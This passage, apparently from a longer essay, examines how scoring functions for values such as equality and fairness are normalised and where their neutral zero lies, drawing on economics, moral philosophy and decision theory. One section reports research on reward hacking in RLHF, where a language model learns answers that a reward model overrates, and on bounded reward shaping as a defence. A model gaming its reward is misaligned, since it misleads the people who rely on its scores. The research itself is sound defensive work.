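| Sum if A can run from 0 to 100 | −0.84 + 0 = −0.84 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 |

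The first state scores higher with the shorter range, and the second scores higher with the longer one. The only difference between the two cases is the highest level A could reach in some third state. If the top of the range is 16, the two states tie.

A designer who adds scores with equal ranges assumes that moving from the worst to the best level of one value matters exactly as much as doing so for any other. That might be true of some pairs of values, but the designer needs a reason to believe it.

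Economists face this problem when they compare people's utilities. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, so one person's numbers can be rescaled without changing anyone else's. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, imagines a cook who switches from Marmite pâté to chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and the other, who loves it, will lose only a little. He shows that if a different positive affine map can be applied to each guest's utility, we can't tell from the numbers which guest is better off, whose gain is larger, or whether a guest is above zero. To compare gains, we must use the same multiplier for both utilities, although their zeros can still differ. A designer who adds scores for equality and fairness also needs a common multiplier.

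The zero-one rule is the simplest way to fix the multipliers. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) apply this rule and add up the resulting utilities. They show that this is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms adapted from Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice. Arrow's original axioms include the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. The reversal in the table violates this axiom because it depends on a level of A that neither state reaches.

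Dhillon and Mertens defend this consequence. If we can only observe preferences, we have to look at how tea and coffee compare with other things a person might get to know how strongly they prefer tea to coffee. So any method that uses the strength of preferences has to let third options affect the ranking. Their main change to Arrow's axiom is to drop the requirement that the group's ranking ignore how strong its members' preferences are. This is a good reply to the complaint that the ranking depends on third options at all, but it doesn't show that the best and worst options are the right ones to use.

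### Objections to the zero-one rule

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the zero-one rule is only one of several that treat everyone alike. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote his alternative in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three options, and Ann finds the first two equally good and the third worthless, while Bob likes only the third. The zero-one rule gives Ann's utilities as 1, 1 and 0, and Bob's as 0, 0 and 1, so all three options tie with a total of 1. Under Sen's alternative, Ann's become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and Bob's don't change, so the third option wins with a total of 1 against 0.5 for each of the others. Both rules apply the same formula to both people, so we can't use that kind of fairness to choose between them.

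The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the zero-one rule in 1995 without appealing to fairness. His argument appears in *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, an AI-written summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that Hausman reportedly called accurate. Suppose utility measures only how far the world satisfies a person's preferences. Then someone at the top of their ranking has their preferences fully satisfied, and someone at the bottom has none satisfied. Anyone who says that one person's bottom is lower than another's must be comparing something other than preference satisfaction. The argument requires bounded utility, because on an unbounded scale every position has an infinite distance above and below it.

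Hausman thought the rule's results were unacceptable, so he concluded that we should stop identifying welfare with satisfied preferences, not that we should use the rule to compare people's welfare. For example, under the rule, people who can imagine great bliss count as worse off than less imaginative people in the same situation, because the more imaginative people are further from the top of their scale. A participant in the discussion below the summary objects that the rule would count a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as being as good as a human's. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, rejects his claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences.

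Hausman's defence carries over well to scoring functions, up to a point. If a score means the degree to which a state satisfies a value, then +1 can mean complete satisfaction for every value, and equal ranges follow naturally. But the score doesn't measure how important the value is, so a perfectly tidy set of accounts and the end of poverty could each score +1 for their own value. The designer still needs to weight the scores before adding them.

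List thinks there are non-arbitrary ways to fix a common scale even though the evidence about preferences doesn't supply one. We can give certain states a special moral significance, or assume a fixed link between utility and something observable. The first method suits a designer of scoring functions, who could ask people to find a loss of equality and a loss of fairness that they consider equally serious, and then set the units so that both losses change the score by the same amount. The ranges might be unequal, but the comparison would rest on a judgement that people can examine.

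### Equal influence for moral theories

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mainly consider people who are unsure which moral theory is true. On one popular view, such a person should multiply each option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then add up the results for each option. This requires a common scale for the theories, and they argue that giving every theory the same range on that scale leads to bad answers.

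They imagine Sophie, who gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The second theory puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. If we count a family of four as 4 lives out of a range of 20 billion, the 1% theory outweighs the 99% theory by about 50 million to one. Bounding both theories prevents either from having unlimited stakes, but it gives enormous influence to a theory that puts nearly every option at the ends of its scale.

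The authors propose to equalise the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) instead. Suppose one value gives half of 100 states a score of −1 and the other half +1. A second value gives one state −1, one state +1, and the other 98 about 0. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1 for the first value and about 0.14 for the second. To equalise them, a designer has to give differences in the second value about seven times as much weight relative to the first. Keeping both values between −1 and +1 then means shrinking the first to a range of about −0.14 to +0.14.

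Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord start their main argument from a flat function, which gives every option the same score and so has no influence on any choice. If we treat a function's scores for all the options as the coordinates of a point, we can measure its distance from the nearest flat function. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so giving every theory's function the same variance puts them all equally far from having no influence. If we instead measure distance by the largest gap on any single option, the same argument leads to equal ranges. They prefer the straight-line distance but admit that it isn't obviously the right one.

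They add a second argument, based on voting power. They measure how much a tiny increase in a theory's probability improves the expected choice by that theory's own standards, and prove that equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this improvement the same for every theory. When they count only how often the increase changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, equal influence requires normalising by a different measure of spread.

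A critic can reply that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, so if a theory treats a decision as unimportant, an accurate scale should show that. The authors raise this objection and disagree about how strong it is. It seems even stronger for values such as equality and fairness, since a designer may have good reasons to let one of them matter less.

Variance also depends on which states the designer counts and how much weight each gets. Counting only the options available in the current choice is easy but can lead to circular advice. Suppose three values rank states X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. When only two states are available, each value's higher-ranked state gets the top score and the other gets the bottom score, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method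 that counts only the available options can produce such circles. They therefore recommend fixing the scale once, over all the options a person might ever face, though they concede that this is much harder to use. Montes and Sierra's formulas also fix the scale once, using the theoretical extremes of each indicator, which avoids this kind of circle.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, describes the work as a failure in a certain sense, because no normalisation clearly stood out. The case for equal variance is still stronger than that for equal ranges when some values use only the ends of their scales. But neither method can determine how much a value matters from the spread of its scores.

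### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Bounds can have a different use when a program maximises a learned score that is only roughly right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons how to score answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a language model is then trained to earn high scores. The language model can find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

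Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several ways of transforming the reward before training on it. They used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 training examples. Their reward model picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs, so it left plenty of errors to exploit. Their own method compares the reward r of a new answer with the reward r₀ of an answer from the model before this training, and uses

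1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer is better. The result lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest when the two answers are equally good, and flattens out as the new answer pulls ahead. By default, they average it over ten reference answers.

After each model had trained for one pass through the data, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model on a standard set of prompts. A model no better than the starting one would win 50% of the time. The win rates below correct for answer length.

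| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reward | None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | Both ends, but moving | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a similar S-shaped curve | Upper end only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | Both ends | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' curve | Both ends | 70.8% |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model. Clipping did no better, probably because its limits move with the average reward, so the ceiling rises as the model finds answers with higher rewards. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, Fu and colleagues found that lower ceilings improved the win rate. The curve's position also matters. With a curve that had the same bounds but started nearly flat and rose steeply later, the model learned slowly at first and then began reward hacking.

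Rescaling by the minimum and maximum came close to the best result. This rescaling is an affine map at any one moment, so most of the benefit in this experiment doesn't seem to require a smooth curve.

Fu and colleagues think bounds help because their training algorithm relies on a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and learns badly when rewards get very large. They support this with a theorem limiting the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their experiments are better evidence, because the critic's errors were much less stable when it was trained with raw rewards, and the new method made less difference with an algorithm that has no critic.

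They also compared their curve with raw rewards on a second dataset of about 43,000 examples. With the larger Gemma2-9B, raw rewards drove the win rate to zero after about 2,600 steps, while training with the curve stayed stable. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with raw rewards but kept a win rate above 60% with the curve. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually under both. To check the automated judge, two of the authors compared 200 pairs of answers from the Gemma2-2B runs with the curve. One preferred the trained model in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, against 68.5% for GPT-5-nano, the automated judge in this part of the study.

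These results support bounding a score that becomes unreliable at high levels. They don't show that answer quality has a ceiling, or that a designer should bound an indicator that measures value accurately. Even with an unreliable score, bounding did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

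## What a neutral score means

Montes and Sierra call a state that scores 0 neutral, but they don't explain what makes it so. Neutral could mean that the indicator is halfway between its worst and best levels, that nothing has changed since the start, that the value has no bearing on the state, or that the state promotes the value in one respect and opposes it just as much in another.

A society of four people is enough to distinguish these readings. From the start, its members have held 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of wealth, and the poorest has had the only vote.

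| Reading of 0 | How to score this society for equality | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway point | Apply 1 − 2G to wealth | 0.5 |
| No change | Subtract the starting score from the current score | 0 |
| Value not engaged | Ask whether equality is at stake | It is, so 0 would be wrong |
| Balance | Average the scores for wealth (0.5) and votes (−0.5) | 0 |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. If one person had always owned everything and had the only vote, the no-change reading would still give 0, but the average would be −0.5. If the units were points in a card game, a designer could reasonably decide that equality wasn't relevant, although 1 − 2G would still give the players 0.5.

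The formulas for the tax society all use the halfway point. The pairwise definition that Montes and Sierra used earlier, where 0 means indifference, is closer to the no-change reading.

### Where equality becomes neutral

Under 1 − 2G, a society scores 0 when its Gini index is 0.5, for example when half of the people share all the wealth equally and the other half have nothing. Few people who care about equality would call this distribution neutral. It scores 0 only because 0.5 is halfway between the lowest and highest values of the index.

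If the indicator is income, most countries would score between 0 and 0.5, because the World Bank's estimates for income or consumption put their index between about 0.25 and 0.5. The United States, at about 0.42, would score 0.16. Brazil, slightly above 0.5, would score just below neutral, and South Africa, whose index was 0.63 in 2014, would score −0.26.

The tax society, however, measures wealth, which is more unequal than income almost everywhere. Estimates for wealth in the United States are usually around 0.8, which would give a score of −0.6. The same formula and neutral point can therefore score the country as promoting or opposing equality, depending on the indicator.

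For two people, Montes and Sierra use 1 − 4G, where G is the Gini index. The score is 0 when G is 0.25, which happens when one person has 75% of the total and the other has 25%. Without the correction for group size, the formula would be 1 − 2G and the same split would score 0.5, so the correction moves the neutral point. Suppose two equally rich pairs each split their wealth 75/25, so that each pair scores 0. If the designer now treats all four people as one society, the Gini index is still 0.25, but the corrected formula for four people, 1 − 8G/3, gives 0.33. The society therefore counts as promoting equality, although each pair was neutral and nobody's wealth has changed.

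The uncorrected formula gives 0.5 in both cases, because its neutral point is the same for groups of every size.

The simulated tax society scores above neutral for equality before the taxes begin. Montes and Sierra report a score of 0.34 under the baseline rules, which leave everyone's wealth unchanged. This score comes from how the program distributes the initial wealth. If it drew the holdings between 50 and 100 instead of between 0 and 100, the Gini index would fall from about 1/3 to about 0.11, and the starting score would rise to about 0.78. A positive equality score for a set of rules may therefore mostly reflect the starting conditions.

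Montes and Sierra avoid this mistake when they divide the credit for a result among the rules. The credits for the best equality rules add up to 0.61, the rise from the baseline's 0.34 to 0.95. They would add up to 0.95 only if the baseline scored 0. Montes and Sierra leave open whether a baseline that scores 0 always exists and whether there can be more than one.

The tax society probably has many combinations of settings that score 0. Suppose the rules take everything from everyone and return it all to the richest fifth. Leaving the evaders aside, 40 people then share all the wealth equally, so the index is 0.8 and the score is −0.6. If a designer moves the settings gradually from the baseline to these rules, and the average score changes smoothly, it has to pass through 0. With twelve settings, there are many routes between the two, and they will generally cross 0 at different places.

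Montes and Sierra doubt that such a baseline would be useful, because it would represent just enough regulation to bring about a neutral outcome, which is hard to interpret. It would be odd in this example, because the "neutral" policy would have to make the society more unequal, raising its Gini index from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Defining "good" through "better"

Philosophers have tried to find a neutral point without choosing an indicator. In *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919), Brogan argued that even if "better" can't be defined, "good" and "bad" can be defined in terms of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he defined something as good if it is better than its negation, and bad if it is worse. For example, it is good that someone is happy if that is better than their not being happy.

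Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed a different definition in 1966. They call a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. A state of affairs is neutral if it has the same value as an indifferent one, good if it is better than an indifferent one, and bad if it is worse. (A "state of affairs" here is anything a sentence can describe, such as that someone is in pain, and not a complete state of a system.)

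The two definitions can disagree about the absence of something bad. Brogan's definition makes the absence of pain good, because it is better that nobody is in pain than that somebody is. But one might think that the mere absence of pain has no more value than the existence of stones, which is neither better nor worse than there being no stones. If so, the absence of pain is only neutral on Chisholm and Sosa's definition.

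In this case, Brogan's definition makes the absence of pain good and the existence of stones not good, which is awkward because the two have equal value. Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a stricter definition that rules this out. Something is good only if it is better than its negation and everything at least as good as it is also better than its own negation. The existence of stones is not better than its negation, so the absence of pain, which has the same value, does not count as good either. Hansson's approach also works when some pairs of things can't be compared.

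To apply these definitions to a scoring function, a designer has to score descriptions that fit many states, such as "the Gini index is below 0.3". One natural way is to average the scores of the states that fit, giving likelier states more weight. Let m be this weighted average over all states. Since m lies between the average for the states that fit a description and the average for those that don't, a description is better than its negation exactly when its average is above m. So m is the neutral score, and it needn't be 0. If the possible states are the random starting distributions of the tax society, m is about 0.33, and the neutral Gini index is about 1/3 instead of 1/2.

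Averaging scores over states gives the designer a neutral point, m, but m depends on how likely each state is. If severe inequality becomes more probable, m falls, and a distribution that used to count as bad can count as good. Averaging also removes the difference between the two definitions, because "better than its negation" and "better than something indifferent" both mean "above m". A designer who scores descriptions this way can't treat the absence of a bad thing as neutral.

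The function f = −G expresses that view more simply. It stays within the bounds and ranks every distribution, and every gamble between distributions, in the same order as 1 − 2G, but it scores perfect equality as neutral and any inequality as negative. On this view, inequality is bad and equality is only its absence. Nothing in the 2022 definition favours 1 − 2G over −G, except perhaps an expectation that some state should strongly promote the value.

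### No value, or a value of zero

Under Chisholm and Sosa's definitions, nothing is good, bad or neutral unless at least one state of affairs is indifferent. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, accepts that such a state exists but objects to the consequence that every state of affairs is good, neutral or bad. He thinks some have no value at all, not even a neutral one.

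His example is a simple hedonism on which the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration. If Smith enjoys a pleasure of intensity 10 for 5 units of time and Brown suffers a pain of intensity 25 for 2 units, the pleasure is worth 50 and the pain −50, so together they balance to a true zero. But the fact that Smith is pleased to intensity 10 has no value on this theory, not even zero, because it doesn't include a duration to multiply by. A fuller description that includes the duration gives the fact a value, which is 50 if the pleasure lasts 5 units and 200 if it lasts 20.

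Zimmerman thinks the same gap appears in less artificial cases. Someone might think it bad that Smith is pleased at Jones's pain, and so hesitate to call it good that Smith is pleased. Calling it neutral would be no better, since some pleasures are good. Zimmerman answers that "Smith is pleased" leaves out what we need to know to assign it a value.

This problem should arise less often with Montes and Sierra's states, which specify every variable on the designer's list, but it can still occur. The states of the tax society contain nothing about privacy, yet a privacy function defined on them would have to return a number for each state. Even a 0 would affect any average that included it. If a society scores 0.6 for each of two values and the designer enters 0 for a third that the model doesn't track, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving the third value out keeps the average at 0.6 and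 shows that the model doesn't cover it.

### Doubts about a neutral point

Some philosophers think that "good" can't be defined in terms of "better". Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not ‘Good’ in Terms of ‘Better’*, objects that earlier definitions rule out reasonable theories of value just by fixing the meanings of words. For instance, someone might hold, perhaps wrongly, that every state of affairs is at least slightly good. On Brogan's definition this is a contradiction, since a state of affairs and its negation can't each be better than the other. Erik Carlson offered new definitions that he claimed avoid the problem, but Gustafsson argues that they don't.

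Scoring functions are usually built by mapping the worst level of an indicator to −1 and the best to +1. This guarantees that some states count as opposing the value and others as promoting it. Such a function can't represent the view that every distribution the system can reach is unacceptable, even if the indicator is well chosen.

A more radical position is that a score of zero represents nothing. Rabenberg (2024), in *No Outcome Is Good, Bad, or Evaluatively Neutral for Anyone*, argues that outcomes have none of these three properties for a person, but adds that his argument is compatible with one outcome being better for someone than another. He begins with a sequence of outcomes whose first member is good for you if any outcome is. Sequences are also a problem for the equality score. If the Gini index rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.001, the score changes sign at 0.5, even though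 nothing noticeable happens to anybody at that point.

The examples in Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Detaching Betterness From Value* (2023) suggest that one thing can be better than another without either being good or bad. If so, a designer can rank the states of a system without claiming that any of them is neutral. The zero point would then be only a convention, as on any interval scale.

### Decisions that depend on the zero

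For many purposes, it is enough to set the zero by convention. Moving it doesn't change which rules have the highest expected score, or the difference between the expected scores of two sets of rules, which Montes and Sierra call relative alignment.

The position of zero matters when the sign of a score has consequences. Suppose a platform permits any change that leaves the equality score above 0. Under 1 − 2G, it permits changes that leave the Gini index below 0.5. Under a formula with its neutral point at 0.25, it would block those that leave the index between 0.25 and 0.5. The position of zero also matters when the scores for two values are multiplied. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 have a smaller product than 0.3 and 0.3, but if all four scores rise by 0.1, the first pair has the larger product.

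The choice of zero affects comparisons between sums over different numbers of cases, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a program ranks processes by the total score of their steps. Ten steps that average −0.1 total −1, and five that average −0.15 total −0.75, so the shorter process ranks higher. If the designer adds 0.2 to the score of each step, the totals become 1 and 0.25, and the longer process ranks higher. When the scores are negative, stopping early avoids further losses, whether or not stopping does any good.

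Population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome discusses a neutral level for lives, the level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. Suppose one population has 100 people at level 90 and another has 10,000 people at level 1. If the neutral level is 0, the totals are 9,000 and 10,000, so the larger population with barely worthwhile lives is better. Many people find this unacceptable, and philosophers call it the Repugnant Conclusion.

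Raising the neutral level to 5 reverses the ranking, since each life now counts for its wellbeing minus 5. The first population scores 8,500 and the second scores −40,000. But adding one miserable person at level −10 now lowers the total by 15, while adding ten people at level 3, whose lives are good for them, lowers it by 20. It would therefore be better to add the miserable person. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, and most people find it at least as bad as the first conclusion.

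Critical-range utilitarianism tries to avoid both conclusions by replacing the neutral level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes a population neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. In *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, Gustafsson (2020) points out that, on the standard version, any population in which every life is bad is not worse than some population in which every life is good. He defends a version that avoids this by adding a fourth category, "undistinguished", to good, bad and neutral. A scoring function can't represent "undistinguished" as 0, because that would make it equal to neutral.

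### Why comparisons can't find it

Comparisons between states can't determine where a scoring function's zero lies, even if the rest of the function is learned from them. Suppose Ada thinks any Gini index above 0.2 opposes equality, and Ben thinks only an index above 0.6 does. If G is the Gini index, Ada's scoring function is 0.2 − G and Ben's is 0.6 − G. Both functions stay between −1 and +1, and they rank all states in the same order.

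Ada and Ben agree about which of any two distributions is better and by how much, so the Bradley-Terry model fits both judges equally well. They also agree about every gamble, but they disagree about whether a Gini index G of 0.4 is good or bad for equality. If a designer rescales both functions to run from −1 to +1, both become 1 − 2G. This hides the disagreement and gives both judges a neutral point of 0.5, which neither accepts.

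Comparisons can locate other states relative to one that the judges already treat as neutral. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017), Nebel uses unconsciousness as such a reference point for experiences. A stretch of life is neutral if the person is unconscious, or if it is neither better nor worse than being unconscious. People can find the zero for their own experiences by asking which ones they would be just as happy to sleep through.

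If the score of a process is the sum of the scores of its steps, comparisons between processes of different lengths can also show which steps score 0. A judge who doesn't care whether a ten-step process continues for an eleventh step in effect gives that step a score of 0. Broome's neutral level works the same way, with an extra person in place of an extra step.

Both methods depend on comparing something with its absence. This makes sense for an experience, a step or a life, but it is hard to see what the absence would be for equality, because a society always has some distribution of wealth.

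### Asking people for the sign

An alternative is to ask people directly whether a case is good, bad or neither. Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), training a language model called Delphi on about 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Its main labels are good, bad and a middle category for acts that are neutral or up to the person. The training data also include comparisons between two actions.

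Sorensen and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, applied three-way labels to individual values. Their dataset, ValuePrism, links about 31,000 human-written situations to some 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 generated. Each link is labelled by whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either depending on the context. The system they trained on this data also predicts whether a value is relevant to the situation. This distinguishes values that are not engaged from those with the middle label, which a single number can't do.

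"Either" doesn't mean neutral, though. For example, the value of safety may support driving a friend home if the driver is sober and the streets are dangerous, but it opposes doing so if the driver is drunk. The description "driving a friend home" leaves out whether the driver is sober, which would settle the matter, just as Zimmerman's example leaves out how long the pleasure lasts. If the two complete situations score 0.8 and −0.8, a score of 0 for the description matches neither of them.

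Even when the middle label does mean neutral, it covers a range of scores rather than a single point. In a standard model for such data, judges call a state good if its score, plus some random variation, is above an upper cut-off, and bad if it is below a lower one. Suppose 50% of judges label a state good, 30% neutral and 20% bad. With the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the upper cut-off equals the state's score and the lower cut-off is about 1.39 below it. The designer still has to choose where to put zero within this range. If zero is halfway between the cut-offs, the state scores about 0.69 on this unbounded scale. If zero is at the upper cut-off, the state scores 0.

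Alfano (2009), in *A danger of definition*, warns that defining "good" and "bad" independently tends to lead to contradiction, and instructions to judges can have this problem. A designer might tell judges that a society supports equality if its Gini index is below 0.3, and opposes equality if one person owns more than half of everything. A society of four people who own 52, 16, 16 and 16 units meets both conditions, because its index is 0.27. Two cut-offs on one scale prevent this, since no score can be both above the upper one and below the lower one.

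Labels give little information about order within a category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson and Liu's way of deriving preferences from them: one option is better than another if the first is good and the second isn't, or if the second is bad and the first isn't. This ranks good above neutral and neutral above bad, but it can't separate two good options, which comparisons can do. Once comparisons have fixed the gaps between the scores, only the neutral point is missing, and labels for a modest number of states near that point should be enough to estimate it.

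That works for one judge, or for judges who agree. If Ada and Ben both label distributions and the designer pools their answers, the estimated neutral point will be a Gini index of about 0.4, even though Ada thinks such a society opposes equality and Ben thinks it promotes equality.

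## What a strongly opposed state means

The simulated tax society starts with a score of about −0.6 for fairness. The score is 2P − 1, where P is the share of tax evaders in the poorest fifth of the population. P is about 0.2 when evaders are no richer or poorer than anyone else. Montes and Sierra report −0.59 for the baseline rules, which set every tax rate to 0.

When there is no tax to pay, the evaders haven't taken anything from anyone, so it's hard to see why this society should count as unfair at all, let alone strongly so. In about one random start in ten, none of the ten evaders is in the poorest fifth, and the society scores −1 before anything has happened.

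The formula can be written as P − (1 − P), the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth minus the share who are not. An evader in the middle of the distribution who has gained nothing from evasion therefore counts against fairness as much as one who has become rich by it. This means the formula can't distinguish a state that merely lacks what fairness requires from one that violates fairness.

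This leads to a strange ranking, in which a society where evasion is usually profitable scores higher for fairness than one with nothing to evade. Under the best rules for equality, the average fairness score is −0.28, so P averages 0.36, well above the baseline. Yet Montes and Sierra's plot of a sample run shows most evaders ending up as the richest people in the society.

A designer could instead count only the evaders in the richest fifth against fairness. The score is then P − R, where R is the share of evaders in that fifth. It is +1 if all evaders are in the poorest fifth, −1 if all are in the richest, and 0 if all are in between. The baseline now averages 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the best rules for equality score below 0 if R is above 0.36, which the plotted run suggests it is. Moving the zero alone doesn't make their score negative. For example, (P − 0.2)/0.8 also gives the baseline 0,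 but it gives the best rules for equality +0.2.

Montes and Sierra use the formula to search for good rules, and any increasing affine map of P leads to the same best rules. But they also define −1 as strong opposition, and someone who reads −0.59 in that sense will wrongly conclude that there is an injustice.

### Lacking a value and violating it

Kant makes the same distinction for people. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he assigns virtue +a, lack of virtue 0 and vice −a. Lack of virtue is moral weakness, which is only the logical negation of virtue, whereas vice works against it. nLab's wiki page on his 1763 essay, *Attempt to Introduce the Concept of Negative Quantities into Philosophy*, describes an earlier version of this idea, which separates logical negation from arithmetic subtraction. A person with an empty bank account and a person with a debt of 100 both lack savings,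 but only the second needs 100 to reach zero.

Kant also thinks that different duties use different parts of the scale. Helping others is an imperfect duty, so we have some freedom over how much to do. Fulfilling it earns merit, or +a, but failing to fulfil it is only 0, unless the person refuses to help on principle. Acting justly, by contrast, earns no merit by itself, although acting out of respect for justice does. On this view, a just act would score 0 and only injustice would move the score away from 0.

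Kant grades people and their principles, which the states of the tax society don't record. His scheme still shows that a value can have a neutral point without having both a positive and a negative side.

Some moral terms have no neutral point. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on the philosopher Selim Berker to contrast "good" and "bad" with "right" and "wrong". Good and bad come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, so something that isn't good need not be bad. Right and wrong don't come in degrees, and an action that isn't right is wrong. If "fair" works like "right", a fairness score of 0 has no clear meaning, and a designer should use a yes-or-no test instead.

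### One-sided and two-sided values

Researchers in multi-criteria decision theory, who study choices between options judged in several respects, call these scales bipolar and unipolar. A bipolar scale has a neutral level with good on one side and bad on the other (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2004, *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*). A unipolar scale has no neutral level but has a lowest level, usually scored 0. According to *A decade of application of Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, most earlier work in the field used unipolar scales.

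Grabisch and Labreuche think a neutral level exists when a comparison involves two opposite notions in ordinary language. "More attractive than" has a neutral level because the opposite of attraction is repulsion. "More allowed than" has no clear neutral level, although it has a top level, full permission. They add that a neutral level is fixed once it exists, even if the scale is otherwise like Celsius, where the zero is a convention.

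This test is a helpful start, but words can be misleading. The opposite of "generous" is "mean", which suggests that generosity has two sides. But if the states of a system record only how much people give away, the lowest possible level is nobody giving anything, which is a lack of generosity and not necessarily meanness. Mapping this level to −1 would count a society where everyone keeps what they own as strongly opposed to generosity. A range from 0 to +1 avoids this.

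Not intruding on people's privacy has the opposite shape. Once there are no intrusions, nothing more can be done for this value, so a natural range is −1 to 0. If the designer stretches the range to +1, an app with no users gets the top score for privacy. That score could then offset a bad score on another value, although the app has done nothing for anyone.

The 2022 definition allows both one-sided ranges, since it doesn't require any state to reach either end. But a designer who combines the scores has to consider what each zero means. A 0 is the worst possible level for generosity, the best for privacy, and somewhere in the middle for equality. Grabisch and Labreuche say that zeros on different scales have the same meaning only if the scales are all bipolar or all unipolar.

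They also claim that a bipolar scale with a highest level must have a lowest one, because such scales are symmetrical. This doesn't hold for every value. A hospital can have a perfect record of harming no one, but there is no natural limit to how much harm it can do.

### Scoring support and opposition separately

A designer can also give each state two scores, one for how far it supports the value and one for how far it opposes it. *Bipolar and bivariate models in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Grabisch, Greco and Pirlot, 2008) illustrates this with a car's top speed. A buyer using a single scale might treat 150 km/h as neutral. With two scales, the buyer might regard 120 km/h as undesirable and 180 km/h as desirable, so a car that reaches 150 km/h gets a positive score for being faster than 120 and a negative score for being slower than 180.

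In the tax society, P can measure support for fairness and R can measure opposition. If five evaders are in the poorest fifth and five are in the richest, both scores are 0.5. If all ten are in the middle, both are 0. P − R is 0 in both cases, so only the separate scores distinguish the first society, where half of the evaders ended up rich, from the second.

Grabisch and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own approach. Their main example is eating chocolate, which brings both pleasure and a feeling of greed. In a footnote, they say it's better to treat taste and the effect on one's diet as two criteria, each with its own scale. They give the example of steamed broccoli, which many people don't enjoy but everyone agrees is healthy. Fairness in the tax society may likewise combine two goals, punishing evaders and preventing them from profiting, in which case each should have its own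 function.

Either way, the designer eventually has to choose between states. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends listing the rewards for different goals separately so that ethical trade-offs stay visible. The designer then looks for the Pareto set, the options that can't be improved on for one goal without a loss for another. This rules out clearly inferior options but doesn't choose between the rest. Grabisch and colleagues report that when people are forced to act, they combine their positive and negative feelings into one, and the negative feelings usually weigh more. If both are as strong as possible, the overall result is negative.

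### Is −1 as bad as +1 is good?

If 0 is neutral and a designer averages the scores, an even chance of −1 or +1 is worth the same as a neutral state. For equality, a coin toss between one person owning everything and everyone owning the same amount is then as good as a guaranteed Gini index of 0.5. Many people would refuse this coin toss. Suppose someone would accept the gamble only if the chance of perfect equality were at least 80%. If the worst state scores −1, that person in effect scores perfect equality at 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

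People who dislike questions about gambles can compare the two distances directly. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a method called MACBETH, in which a judge says which of two options is more attractive and whether the difference is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. If the judge calls the step from worst to neutral "extreme" and the step from neutral to best "moderate", equal distances misrepresent the judge's view.

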